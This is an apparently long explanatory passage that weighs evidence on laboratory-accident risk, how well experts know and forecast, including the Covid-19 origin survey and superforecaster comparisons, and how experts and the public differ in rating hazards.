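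Some gaps in the records make laboratories look more dangerous than they are. Deaths are much harder to hide than mild fevers, so the 2.6% fatality rate among recorded infections probably overstates how deadly laboratory infections are. Reports can also increase without laboratories becoming more dangerous. Manheim and Lewis think that US laboratories now report more possible releases because they have become more willing to report, while the number of infections has held steady or fallen.

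Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate without a figure for how much work people did. That figure is usually missing, although the NIH's infectious disease institute did count its hours. Nobody even knows how many level 3 laboratories exist. The United States had 1,362 in 2008, and the world total is probably several thousand. Almost 79% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found happened in North America, but without knowing the hours worked, nobody can tell whether laboratories there are more dangerous, busier or more open about infections. The Select Agent Program publishes how many people have approval to handle the agents (8,902 at the end of 2024), but some of them may work with the agents every day and others hardly ever.

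Past accidents are an even poorer guide to an event that has never happened. No experiment that made a flu virus more transmissible is known to have caused an outbreak. Few laboratories have done such work, so suppose that ten had done it for ten years. By the rule of three, 100 laboratory-years without a pandemic would show only that the yearly risk per laboratory is probably below 3%. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of 0.1% were right, 100 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic about nine times out of ten. We would therefore expect a clean record whether Fouchier or his critics are correct, so neither side can use it to refute the other.

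### Checking what the experts said

Racaniello's statement that there had been no disaster is well supported for regulated American research, but less so for the world as a whole, given the death in Beijing and what may have happened in 1977. The evidence also counts against the fear that any laboratory accident could start an epidemic, since the great majority of reported releases infect nobody and most infections do not spread beyond the first person.

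When 39 flu researchers announced a pause in their research in 2012, they gave assurances that highly trained people had done the work in secure facilities. Training and good equipment surely prevent some accidents, but not all. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) examined nine accidents that led to infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber that its inventor, a professor there, had called "foolproof". Neither example gives an accident rate for experienced people, who may simply do more of the dangerous work. Still, having expert staff is not enough to show that an experiment is safe.

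Ebright was right that there were precedents both for a worker infecting other people, as the Beijing student did, and for an employee releasing a pathogen on purpose. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had taken the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked on defences against it. The Select Agent Program now has the FBI check everyone who applies to handle the agents, and in 2024 it turned away 18 people. These checks can find a criminal record, but a trusted specialist with a clean past would pass them.

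## Tests of what experts know and how well they judge

Experienced staff still have accidents, but their training might make them better than other people at judging which experiments are dangerous. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Sociologists have checked whether an outsider can learn to talk like a specialist. Survey teams have asked scientists what they believe about a disputed event and how often they think about risk. Forecasting researchers have compared experts' predictions with what later happened, and only these comparisons can show whether the experts were right.

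### Passing as a physicist

Harry Collins, the sociologist who spent time among gravitational-wave physicists, wanted to know how far someone could get with only interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field's work without being able to do it. He and his colleagues test this with an "imitation game". A judge from a group puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The pretender passes if judges can't tell which is which. The computing pioneer Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a similar parlour game, in which men and women pretended to be each other.

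Collins's team tried the game with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about colour. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins said that judges with normal colour vision could not tell them from people who see colour. Blind people pretending to be sighted also did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, presumably because blind people hear sighted people talk all the time, while sighted people rarely hear blind people talk.

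Collins also took the test himself, answering questions about gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from events such as collisions between stars. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

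The earlier test was small, with nine judges comparing one pair of people. In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate one, partly because he had been spending less time with the physicists and suspected that his expertise was fading. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers who did not know who had written each answer scored it from one point ("Does not know GW physics") to four ("Knows GW physics"), so totals could range from 8 to 32.

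| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins scored close to the specialists. The astronomers scored only slightly better than the social scientists, although they worked down the corridor from the physicists and had attended their seminars for years. A doctorate in physics was therefore a poor guide to who understood this branch of physics. Collins concluded that there are no general-purpose "science experts in white coats". His result supports Ballantyne's warning about experts who judge questions outside their own field.

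The right-hand column matters more for the public. The two social scientists with no connection to the work gave everybody roughly the same marks. Collins took this as a sign that all experts look alike to outsiders, though two people are weak evidence. He then asked two physicists at another university who did not work on gravitational waves to mark the same answers. One gave every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. If physicists have this much trouble recognizing who knows a neighbouring field, newspaper readers will have at least as much trouble choosing between two experts by comparing their answers.

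### What passing does not prove

Collins could not do a calculation in gravitational-wave physics, contribute to a paper or help build a detector. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, state that the game tests understanding in conversation, not practical ability. They think such understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, and note that managers of technical projects and reviewers of papers already rely on it.

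They also make a bolder conjecture, that someone who has only ever talked about a field could in principle become as fluent in its language as the people who do the work. They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove, because a person who fails the test may not have spent enough time with the specialists, and a person who passes may have learned some of what they know in ways other than talking.

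Fluency also goes out of date. One of the 2015 questions was about what kinds of interference a detector avoids by being underground. Collins thought the main one was changes in the air's gravitational pull as wind alters its density, and he marked the physicists' answers as wrong. After many inquiries he learned that his answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that wind mattered little and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the surface of the ground. He had no warning that they had changed their minds, and a retired specialist or a critic who last studied a subject ten years ago could make the same mistake.

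Collins felt the loss of "domain-specific discrimination" more strongly. This is his term for the ability to tell which claims specialists take seriously, and he says it takes years to acquire. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed for decades to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper reporting new evidence. To an outsider it looked like a potential Nobel prize, but Weber's reputation had fallen so low that other physicists ignored it. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. When physicists began emailing one another about a possible detection in September 2015, Collins knew roughly 20 of the 45 people writing. He thinks he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

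This is an advantage specialists have over people who learn a subject from its published papers. But physicists who ignore a paper because of its author's reputation will miss it if he is right.

A more basic limit of the imitation game is that specialists mark it. A high score means that someone answers as specialists would, so an outsider who had absorbed all of a field's mistakes would get full marks. In early 1954, expert bomb designers underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion, and an outsider who answered as they did would have made the same mistake.

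### A survey on the origin of Covid-19

John Halstead, a political philosopher making a documentary about the origin of Covid-19, noticed that people on both sides claimed to know what most experts thought, though nobody had data. According to Medical Brief, a medical news digest, he took the problem to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, which hired a company to survey scientists anonymously. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

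The team invited 1,138 scientists and got usable answers from 168, or 15%. The respondents were 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics, from 47 countries. To protect people from retaliation, the team left out every country that Freedom House rates as "not free". This excluded China, where the scientists closest to the evidence work.

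On average, the respondents put the chance that the virus passed naturally from animals to people at 77%, and the chance of a research-related accident at 21%. Their estimates varied widely. Half of the respondents put the chance of a natural origin at 90% or more, and a quarter put it between 96% and 100%, but one in five put the chance of some other origin at 50% or more.

Ackerman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between virologists and epidemiologists on whether a laboratory accident had killed millions, though with about 75 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. A sceptic might have expected virologists to rule out such an accident more firmly, because they would have more to lose if it had happened. The professions did differ on how likely a laboratory accident was to cause the next pandemic, with virologists answering 8% on average and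 epidemiologists 21%. Virologists' lower estimate could reflect their greater knowledge of laboratory precautions or their greater stake in the answer, and the survey cannot separate the two.

The low response rate was easy to criticize. But the average for a natural origin among everyone invited would have been below 50% only if the 970 people who did not take part had averaged below about 45%, which would mean they thought very differently from those who answered. Scientists who had publicly dismissed a laboratory origin and later changed their minds might have avoided the subject, but those who had kept their doubts private had a rare chance to express them anonymously.

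Critics also disliked the use of "snowball sampling", in which invited scientists could suggest others, because people may suggest colleagues who agree with them. The survey team later counted 30 respondents who had been recommended by 17 others. These recommendations may have shifted the result a little but could not have produced it, because even if all 30 had been completely certain of a natural origin, the remaining 138 would still have given it an average probability of 72%.

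Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes gain-of-function research of concern, read the same figures as evidence of hidden dissent. In *Specialist Opinion*, he called the 21% "huge" and inferred that a silent minority would speak up if guaranteed anonymity. He mistook the 21%, an average probability, for a share of scientists, but his point still holds because about a fifth of the respondents did doubt that a natural origin was the more likely explanation.

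Wain-Hobson also asked how scientists could hold strong opinions when 51% of them thought that major gaps remained in the research. Another 37% wanted some more research, and only 12% wanted none. Someone can reasonably be fairly sure of a conclusion while knowing that evidence is missing, but anyone who put the chance at 97% and also reported major gaps would find his question harder to answer.

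### The paper that did not exist

In the questionnaire, the team asked respondents which of eight publications on the origin of the virus they knew. One in three claimed to know the last, "Hanlen et al. (2022)", a fake that the team had added to check whether people were answering carefully and truthfully.

Only 22% said they knew of DEFUSE, a real document at the centre of the dispute. It is a 2018 grant proposal for coronavirus research from EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The US military research agency DARPA turned it down. People who suspect a laboratory accident see the proposal as evidence that scientists had planned to make a virus like the one that causes Covid-19. In the survey, 11% of respondents said they knew none of the publications on the list.

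Gilles Demaneuf, a data scientist in a group that argues for a laboratory origin, said that at least 78% of the experts were "very badly informed" and that a third were lying or easily confused. Seth Baum, who directs the think tank and helped write the report, agreed that the answers about the fake paper were curious. But he argued that a person can be an expert on a subject without knowing every study of it, and that respondents who knew more of the publications gave much the same answers about the origin as those who knew fewer.

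Baum's first defence is reasonable. A virologist may know a great deal about how coronaviruses jump between species, which is relevant, without having read a rejected grant proposal. The fake paper's title, "Microbiological origins of SARS-CoV-2", was also bland enough that an honest person could confuse it with a real one. But even a good virologist has not weighed one side's case if she does not know that side's main document.

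The second defence is weaker than it looks because it depends on what respondents said they had read, and a third of them had just said they knew a paper that did not exist. Errors like these make it harder to separate well-read from poorly read respondents, so they could have hidden a real difference of opinion between the two groups. The 22% could also be too high for the same reason.

The 77% is still decent evidence of what virologists and epidemiologists outside China believed in early 2024, which was what Halstead set out to learn. It is much weaker evidence of where the virus came from, because many respondents were probably relying on general knowledge and what colleagues had told them.

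### Forecasters answer the same question

Halstead also put the question to "superforecasters," people who have ranked in the top 1% to 2% for accuracy among more than 100,000 participants in forecasting contests, mostly about world events. They were not chosen for their knowledge of viruses. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes how 54 of them discussed the origin of the virus online for ten weeks, exchanging more than 750 comments.

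| | Scientists in the survey | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 168 | 54 |
| Average for a natural origin | 77% | 74% |
| Average for a research-related accident | 21% | 25% |
| Dissenters | About 1 in 5 gave 50% or more to an origin other than natural | 10 of 54 thought an accident most likely |

The two sets of figures are very close. The superforecasters could not have copied the survey at first, because they already put the probability of a natural origin at 73% on 8 December 2023, two months before the survey came out. In late December Halstead gave them a reading list with papers for both sides, and their figure fell to 67%. It rose to 74% after they had studied recent genetic research and discussed how often viruses have jumped from animals to people.

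The superforecasters still relied on knowledge of virology. Several were scientists or medical professionals with expert knowledge of epidemiology or virology, and they helped the others interpret the studies. The rest read papers that virologists had written. A group with no access to specialists' work might have done far worse.

By the end, most of the superforecasters roughly agreed on technical matters such as how often viruses jump between species. They disagreed mainly about the behaviour of Chinese officials. Some thought officials were hiding an accident, while others thought an authoritarian government would have been just as secretive in any crisis it couldn't control. Virologists have no special training in interpreting that behaviour, and someone who studies the Chinese government might be a better guide to it.

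Nobody can yet check either group's answers, because the origin of the virus was still in dispute in August 2026. That month, Weissman (2026) argued that the virus had reached people before the outbreak at the Wuhan market, and in a different place. An earlier analysis by Weissman had been on the superforecasters' reading list as part of the case for an accident.

Even if the virus's origin were known for certain, the two groups' scores would differ little. Forecasting researchers often score a probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the virus had a natural origin, the scientists' average would score (1 − 0.77)² = 0.05 and the superforecasters' (1 − 0.74)² = 0.07. If it did not, the scores would be 0.59 and 0.55. Finding out which group judges better takes dozens or hundreds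 of questions, and a single one provides almost no evidence.

### How accurate are experts' predictions?

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely should occur. Calibration is a different skill from knowing a subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades measuring it in experts on politics and economics.

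*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, reports on tens of thousands of predictions by 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic trends for a living. On average, their predictions were little better than chance. Specialists in a region or subject predicted it no better than well-read experts from other fields, and simple statistical rules outperformed both. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

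It would be unfair to apply this directly to virologists. A virologist who predicts that a virus will not grow in a certain kind of cell usually finds out within weeks and can learn from her mistakes. Political experts wait years to find out, and can often argue afterwards that they were nearly right. But when the virologist estimates the chance that her experiment will start a pandemic, she is in a worse position than they are. She has never had a result to check such an estimate against, so her record of predicting what happens in cells is no reason to expect the estimate to be accurate.

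Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the research project that identified the first superforecasters. The project won a four-year US government competition that began in 2011 and involved about 500 questions. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells its methods, reports that the forecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predict dangers to humanity over the rest of the century. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction than nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence. The organizers worried that discussing engineered pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about them only in separate surveys before and after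 the main tournament, where participants debated their forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

The specialists in biological risk were more worried about engineered pathogens than the superforecasters were. Only 14 of these specialists answered the survey before the tournament and only seven answered the one after it, so this is weak evidence that those who know most about the danger fear it most. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a 2026 forum post, reports that 12 of the experts were graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and that 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on preventing human extinction. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, so some of the specialists' extra worry may have come before their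 expertise.

Newer surveys have not solved the problem. The post describes a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute approached 1,500 people with expertise in biosecurity or laboratory biology and warned them that the questions would take 5 to 15 hours. The 46 people who finished put the chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe in 2028 at 0.3%. In 2026 Sabra and colleagues invited 25 experienced biosecurity experts to take another survey, and 13 agreed. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly more concerned about natural ones. The post rates this as the best designed of the three surveys. Its response rate of about 50% is better than the 2025 survey's 3%, but one or two different answers would noticeably change a result based on 13 people.

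By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall. This is evidence against ignoring either group in favor of the other. It doesn't settle which group to believe about engineered pathogens, because their records were similar and people who predict the next three years well may not predict the next 75 well.

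The experts did have an advantage in one field, artificial intelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organizers say both groups underestimated its progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters often start from the past rate of change, which works badly when the pace is about to increase. People inside a field may notice the change sooner. A virologist, for example, might be the first to realize that a new technique had made some kind of experiment much easier.

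### Do life scientists think about the risks of their work?

Someone can be able to assess a danger and still rarely think about it. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked life scientists at a prestigious American university how often they considered the risks of their own laboratory's work. Relman is the Stanford microbiologist who voted in 2012 against publishing Fouchier's paper.

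In early 2022 the researchers emailed 347 people who altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Just over half responded, and the researchers discarded answers from people who had rushed or failed attention checks, which left 127 participants. To keep the survey short, they asked most participants about only one of three dangers: laboratory accidents (35 people), someone deliberately misusing material from the laboratory (37), or publishing results that might help someone cause harm (33). The remaining 22 answered other questions.

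The researchers asked participants how often a typical scientist in their research community ought to consider risk, and compared the answer with how often each participant considered it.

| Danger | Professors who met their own standard | Other researchers who met their own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Harmful use of published results | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

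Of 84 people, 17 thought about the danger they were asked about as often as they believed a typical colleague should. Among non-professors, the most common answer about both deliberate misuse and harmful publication was that they had never or almost never considered it. Of those asked about accidents, 70% had taken a course on the subject, compared with 13% of those asked about misuse and 7% of those asked about publication.

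Indifference does not seem to be the cause, since most participants agreed that considering these risks was unofficially their responsibility, including 93% of those asked about publication. But most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risk, and only seven people thought the pressures encouraged it. One participant feared that science would lose its openness in "mazes of senseless bureaucracy".

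The groups were very small, especially the professors, with six or seven in each row, and everyone worked at one university. Greene and colleagues argue that the scientists who ignored the invitation were probably even less interested in risk, so the results would understate the problem. This is plausible, but nobody has checked. People may also have overstated how often a typical colleague should think about danger, because a high standard sounds responsible.

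We can learn little from the results about teams like Fouchier's. Only four participants worked at biosafety level 3 and none at level 4, and most thought their laboratories could do little or no harm even if they were careless. Someone who studies harmless bacteria has less reason to think about misuse every month than someone who makes flu viruses more transmissible. Still, a person can become an accomplished life scientist in the United States without taking a course on how others might misuse the work.

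### What a specialist credential certifies

When someone has a doctorate and a post in virology, other virologists have watched her work for years and judged her competent. That is good evidence that she can predict how a virus will behave in familiar experiments, spot a badly designed experiment and tell which papers her colleagues take seriously. The public has no easy substitute for these skills. Collins needed years of near-constant contact with physicists to acquire some of the equivalent skills in a single field.

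No examiner tests whether a virologist has read the main documents in a particular dispute, whether her probability estimates are calibrated, or whether she has thought about how someone could misuse her results. She may well meet all three standards, but a journalist who wants to know has to ask her. Her answers may show that she is better qualified than her critics, who may not have read the documents either and often have no record of predictions.

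Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office publishes a short checklist, the Dual-Use Quickscan, that helps scientists anywhere check a project for possible misuse. Calibration would take longer to establish because pandemics are too rare to practise on, but laboratories could start with common events. Each January, staff could record the probability of a needlestick injury, a failed airflow alarm or a mislabelled sample that year, and in December they could compare their predictions with what happened. If 50 laboratories made ten such predictions each, they would have 500 results within a year, which is about the number of questions in the competition that identified the first superforecasters.

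## Surveys comparing expert and public ratings of risk

Most people have never estimated the probability of a laboratory accident, but they can say whether one hazard seems riskier than another. In the 1970s three psychologists in Oregon, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, began collecting such judgements to find out why some technologies alarm people far more than others that cause more deaths. Researchers still use their method, the psychometric approach, to compare experts with the public, but disagree about how much the method explains and how much the two groups differ.

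### Rating 30 hazards

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, vaccination, police work and nuclear power. Some participants judged how much each one benefited society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. Those judging risk sorted the 30 from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so something that seemed 20 times as risky would score 200.

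Everyone then rated the 30 hazards on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can protect someone
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people dread it or have learned to live with it
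- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings overlap. People who think a risk is new usually also think that scientists understand it poorly, so the second rating adds little information to the first. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores. In this survey, two scores accounted for 80% of the variation in the hazards' average ratings on the nine scales. Psychologists later called them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. It scores high on dread risk if it provokes gut fear, can kill many people at once and is usually fatal when something goes wrong. Nuclear power scored unusually high on both.

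### What experts and the public counted as risk

*Rating the Risks*, by the same psychologists, compares the risk ratings of the League members, students, members of a local club and a mixed group of 15 experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the club members ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. However, the experts rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power as riskier than the other groups did.

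The psychologists had estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' average ratings correlated so closely with these estimates that the psychologists thought the experts took "risk" to mean yearly deaths. The League members' ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

In several branches of risk research, "risk" normally means expected deaths, according to *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. The paper gives a typical example from the 1980s. The worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people, but they put its probability at one in 100 million per reactor-year. That works out to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year, about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents. Someone who measures risk this way can therefore give very little weight to the accident that other people fear most.

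The lay groups took the potential for disaster into account. When the psychologists asked them how many people nuclear power would kill if next year were disastrous, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers.

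The experts rated the hazards on the nine scales much as everyone else did. They agreed, for example, that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But their ratings of how risky the 30 hazards were were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The psychologists could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much those groups dreaded a hazard, how often they thought a mishap would be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. Slovic concluded that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do, including dread and the potential for disaster as well as the usual death toll.

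If he is right, teaching people the yearly death toll would not end the disagreement. But part of the disagreement was factual. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths from an accident that engineers think could kill 3,300 disagrees with them about what reactors can do. The League members had also been asked about the risk of dying. They may have had a broader idea of risk, or they may have tried to estimate deaths and let their dread push the answer up. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

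### Objections to the averages and the samples

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, thinks the psychometric approach explains much less than its supporters believe. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he calculated that it explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. He called the stronger results a "statistical illusion", because researchers had analysed each hazard's average rating instead of individual people's ratings.

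An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that dread contributes 1 unit of variation to people's ratings and personal quirks contribute 4, so dread explains 20% of the variation. If a researcher averages the ratings of 100 people, their quirks mostly cancel out and contribute only 4/100 of a unit. Dread now explains 1/1.04 of the variation, or 96%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

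Averages can explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than X-rays, but they are little help in explaining why a radiation researcher fears nuclear power less than her neighbour does. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the approach on this point, reporting that its factors explain individuals' ratings better than earlier work had suggested. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), Sjöberg had already dismissed similar optimism about two other papers. He complained that one had a very small convenience sample, the other had a very low response rate, and both explained as little variation as usual.

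Sjöberg reported that his own model seemed to explain well over 30% to 40% of the variation, using people's attitude to a technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their specific fears. The model may not explain the ratings better even though it predicts them better, since people who dislike and fear nuclear power unsurprisingly rate it as risky.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and a sample of 15 experts from assorted fields cannot represent any one profession. In the later studies, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways that affect how people rate risks. If the experts are mostly middle-aged men with doctorates and the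 public sample is not, age, sex and education could explain a gap that seems to come from expertise.

Rowe and Wright's review makes it unsafe to assume that experts' lower ratings of risk are the correct ones. It does not prove that experts and the public agree. Some of the differences are large, and a difference can be real even if the studies of it are poor.

To find out whether experts or the public are more accurate, researchers need hazards with known death rates and a question that has only one meaning. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) therefore asked about frequencies of death instead of "risk". They compared underwriters, who judge risks for insurance companies, with university students. The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to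 die from the conditions in the survey. They also underestimated how much deadlier some conditions were than others. For example, someone might think one disease was ten times as deadly as another when it was really a hundred times as deadly. But both groups were good at ranking the conditions, so ordinary people may be better at judging which dangers are greater than at estimating how likely each is to kill.

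### The same survey in 2013

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 survey with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The participants ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order as the League members had. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Participants rated only handguns as riskier than nuclear power. The nine scales again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk.

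Nuclear power, however, had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor. People also now gave higher risk ratings to hazards whose dangers they thought were well known, such as smoking and handguns. This result does not fit the popular idea that the public simply fears the unfamiliar. But newer hazards did get higher risk ratings when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight characteristics constant.

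People had also become readier to accept risks. In 1978, half of all judgements were that a hazard should be safer, compared with only about a quarter in 2013. The League members had mostly wanted to reduce the risks they rated highest, but the 2013 participants showed no clear tendency to want this. They gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, considered the present level of danger from handguns acceptable, so a high risk rating does not necessarily mean that people want stricter rules.

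The League members were unusually concerned about the environment, so some of these changes may come from comparing different kinds of people. The 2013 participants also agreed less with one another about the order of the hazards by risk, scoring 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), compared with 0.50 in 1978. This supports Sjöberg's complaint that averages hide a great deal. No experts took part in 2013, so the survey cannot show whether experts and the public now disagree less.

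Researchers have also used the approach in Norway, Hungary, South Korea and elsewhere. Sjöberg (2006) argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that nearly all of these replications used the same misleading method, so they show only that the method keeps giving the same result.

### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The size of the disagreement depends on the subject. *Lingering gaps permeate public perception of science* (Richler, 2015) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 2,002 members of the American public and 3,748 members of a large scientific association. In the survey, 57% of the public and 12% of the scientists considered genetically modified food unsafe. The gap was much smaller for childhood vaccines, which 68% of the public and 86% of the scientists wanted to make compulsory.

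The association admits scientists from every field, so few of the respondents can have been specialists in genetically modified crops. Specialist knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the 45-point gap. The scientists may have had a better basic understanding of genetics, or they may have trusted colleagues who knew the subject.

Opinions also differ within a single profession. For *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea*, Seong, Kwon and colleagues (2017) surveyed 120 people at a scientific meeting in December 2015. One question was whether radiation might harm health even at a few microsieverts, an amount that occurs in nature.

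| | Agreed that it might harm health | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean public | 55% | 25% |
| Researchers with less than 1 year's experience | 36% | 48% |
| Researchers with 11 or more years' experience | 5% | 90% |

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. There were only 25 newcomers and 20 veterans, so the 5% was one person. The figures for the public came from an earlier survey, published about a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, which offered five possible answers instead of seven. The difference in timing and the difference in answer options could each have changed the size of the gap.

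The survey also shows why Rowe and Wright worried about demographics. Women among the researchers were more concerned than men, averaging 3.38 on the seven-point scale compared with 2.58 for men. When Seong and colleagues accounted for age, seniority, experience and how often people used radiation, more than half of that difference disappeared. The rest could have been due to chance, but the difference between newcomers and veterans remained.

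There was also no agreed answer against which to mark the three groups, because scientists still dispute the effects of doses below 100 millisieverts. That threshold is over 10,000 times the dose in the question. Some large studies of nuclear workers have found extra cancers in that range, but other researchers consider the evidence too uncertain. The veterans were confident that a few microsieverts do no harm, yet 18 of the 20 also wanted more biological research on low doses.

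Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported that American nanotechnology researchers, who work with materials made of extremely small particles, were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems from the technology. Nobody knew much about what such particles did inside the body, and the researchers were better placed to realize this.

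Song and Zhang (2022), in *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry*, surveyed 220 miners and 86 managers at two lead and zinc mines in China, along with 96 technical experts from 20 universities. The experts did not rate either accidents or occupational disease as less risky than the miners and managers did, contrary to what Song and Zhang had expected.

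| | Accidents | Occupational disease |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 3.55 | 3.90 |
| Managers | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Experts | 3.71 | 4.14 |

*Average perceived risk; a higher score means more worry.*

The experts were the most worried about disease, which can take years to appear and is easy to overlook. The miners were the least worried about accidents, which they faced themselves.

### Five explanations

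The simplest explanation for the gap is that experts know more, which could make them either more or less worried than the public, but professional interest could also explain it. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study consistent with both explanations. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in buildings, as high as the public did. Radon causes many lung cancers, so someone who followed the evidence could easily have given both ratings. But the experts' careers depended on nuclear technology and not on radon, so professional interest would lead to the same ratings. Sjöberg thinks the pattern is general, and that experts judge risks much as the public does except for those they are responsible for managing.

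A second explanation is that experts and the public have different values. Two people may expect the same number of deaths and still differ about how bad a risk is, because one of them cares more that the victims had no choice or that a whole town could die together. Some social scientists trace people's fears to their beliefs about how society should work. Sjöberg calculated that this "Cultural Theory" explains only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk. His result is evidence against Cultural Theory, but people could still give extra weight to involuntary or catastrophic risks for other reasons.

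People may also get used to a danger. Seong and colleagues admit that the veteran researchers might have become less alert after years of handling radiation without an exposure warning. The miners' low rating for accidents could have the same cause. If the veterans' confidence came mainly from training, we might expect concern to fall mostly early in a career. Average concern showed little trend among researchers with between one and ten years' experience (3.00, then 3.32, then 2.94), but dropped to 1.60 among the veterans. With groups this small, the late drop could be partly chance, but it fits habit at least as well as it fits training.

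Self-selection could produce the same figures without anyone changing their mind. Students who fear radiation are unlikely to choose a career in it, which might explain why even the newcomers were less worried than the public. Worried researchers might also leave the field. Suppose 100 people enter it, 36 of them worried, and none of the other 64 leaves. For the worried share to fall to 5%, about 33 of the 36 would have to leave, which is hard to believe. But because only 20 veterans answered, the true share of worried veterans could be as high as 25%, in which case only 15 of the 36 would have to leave.

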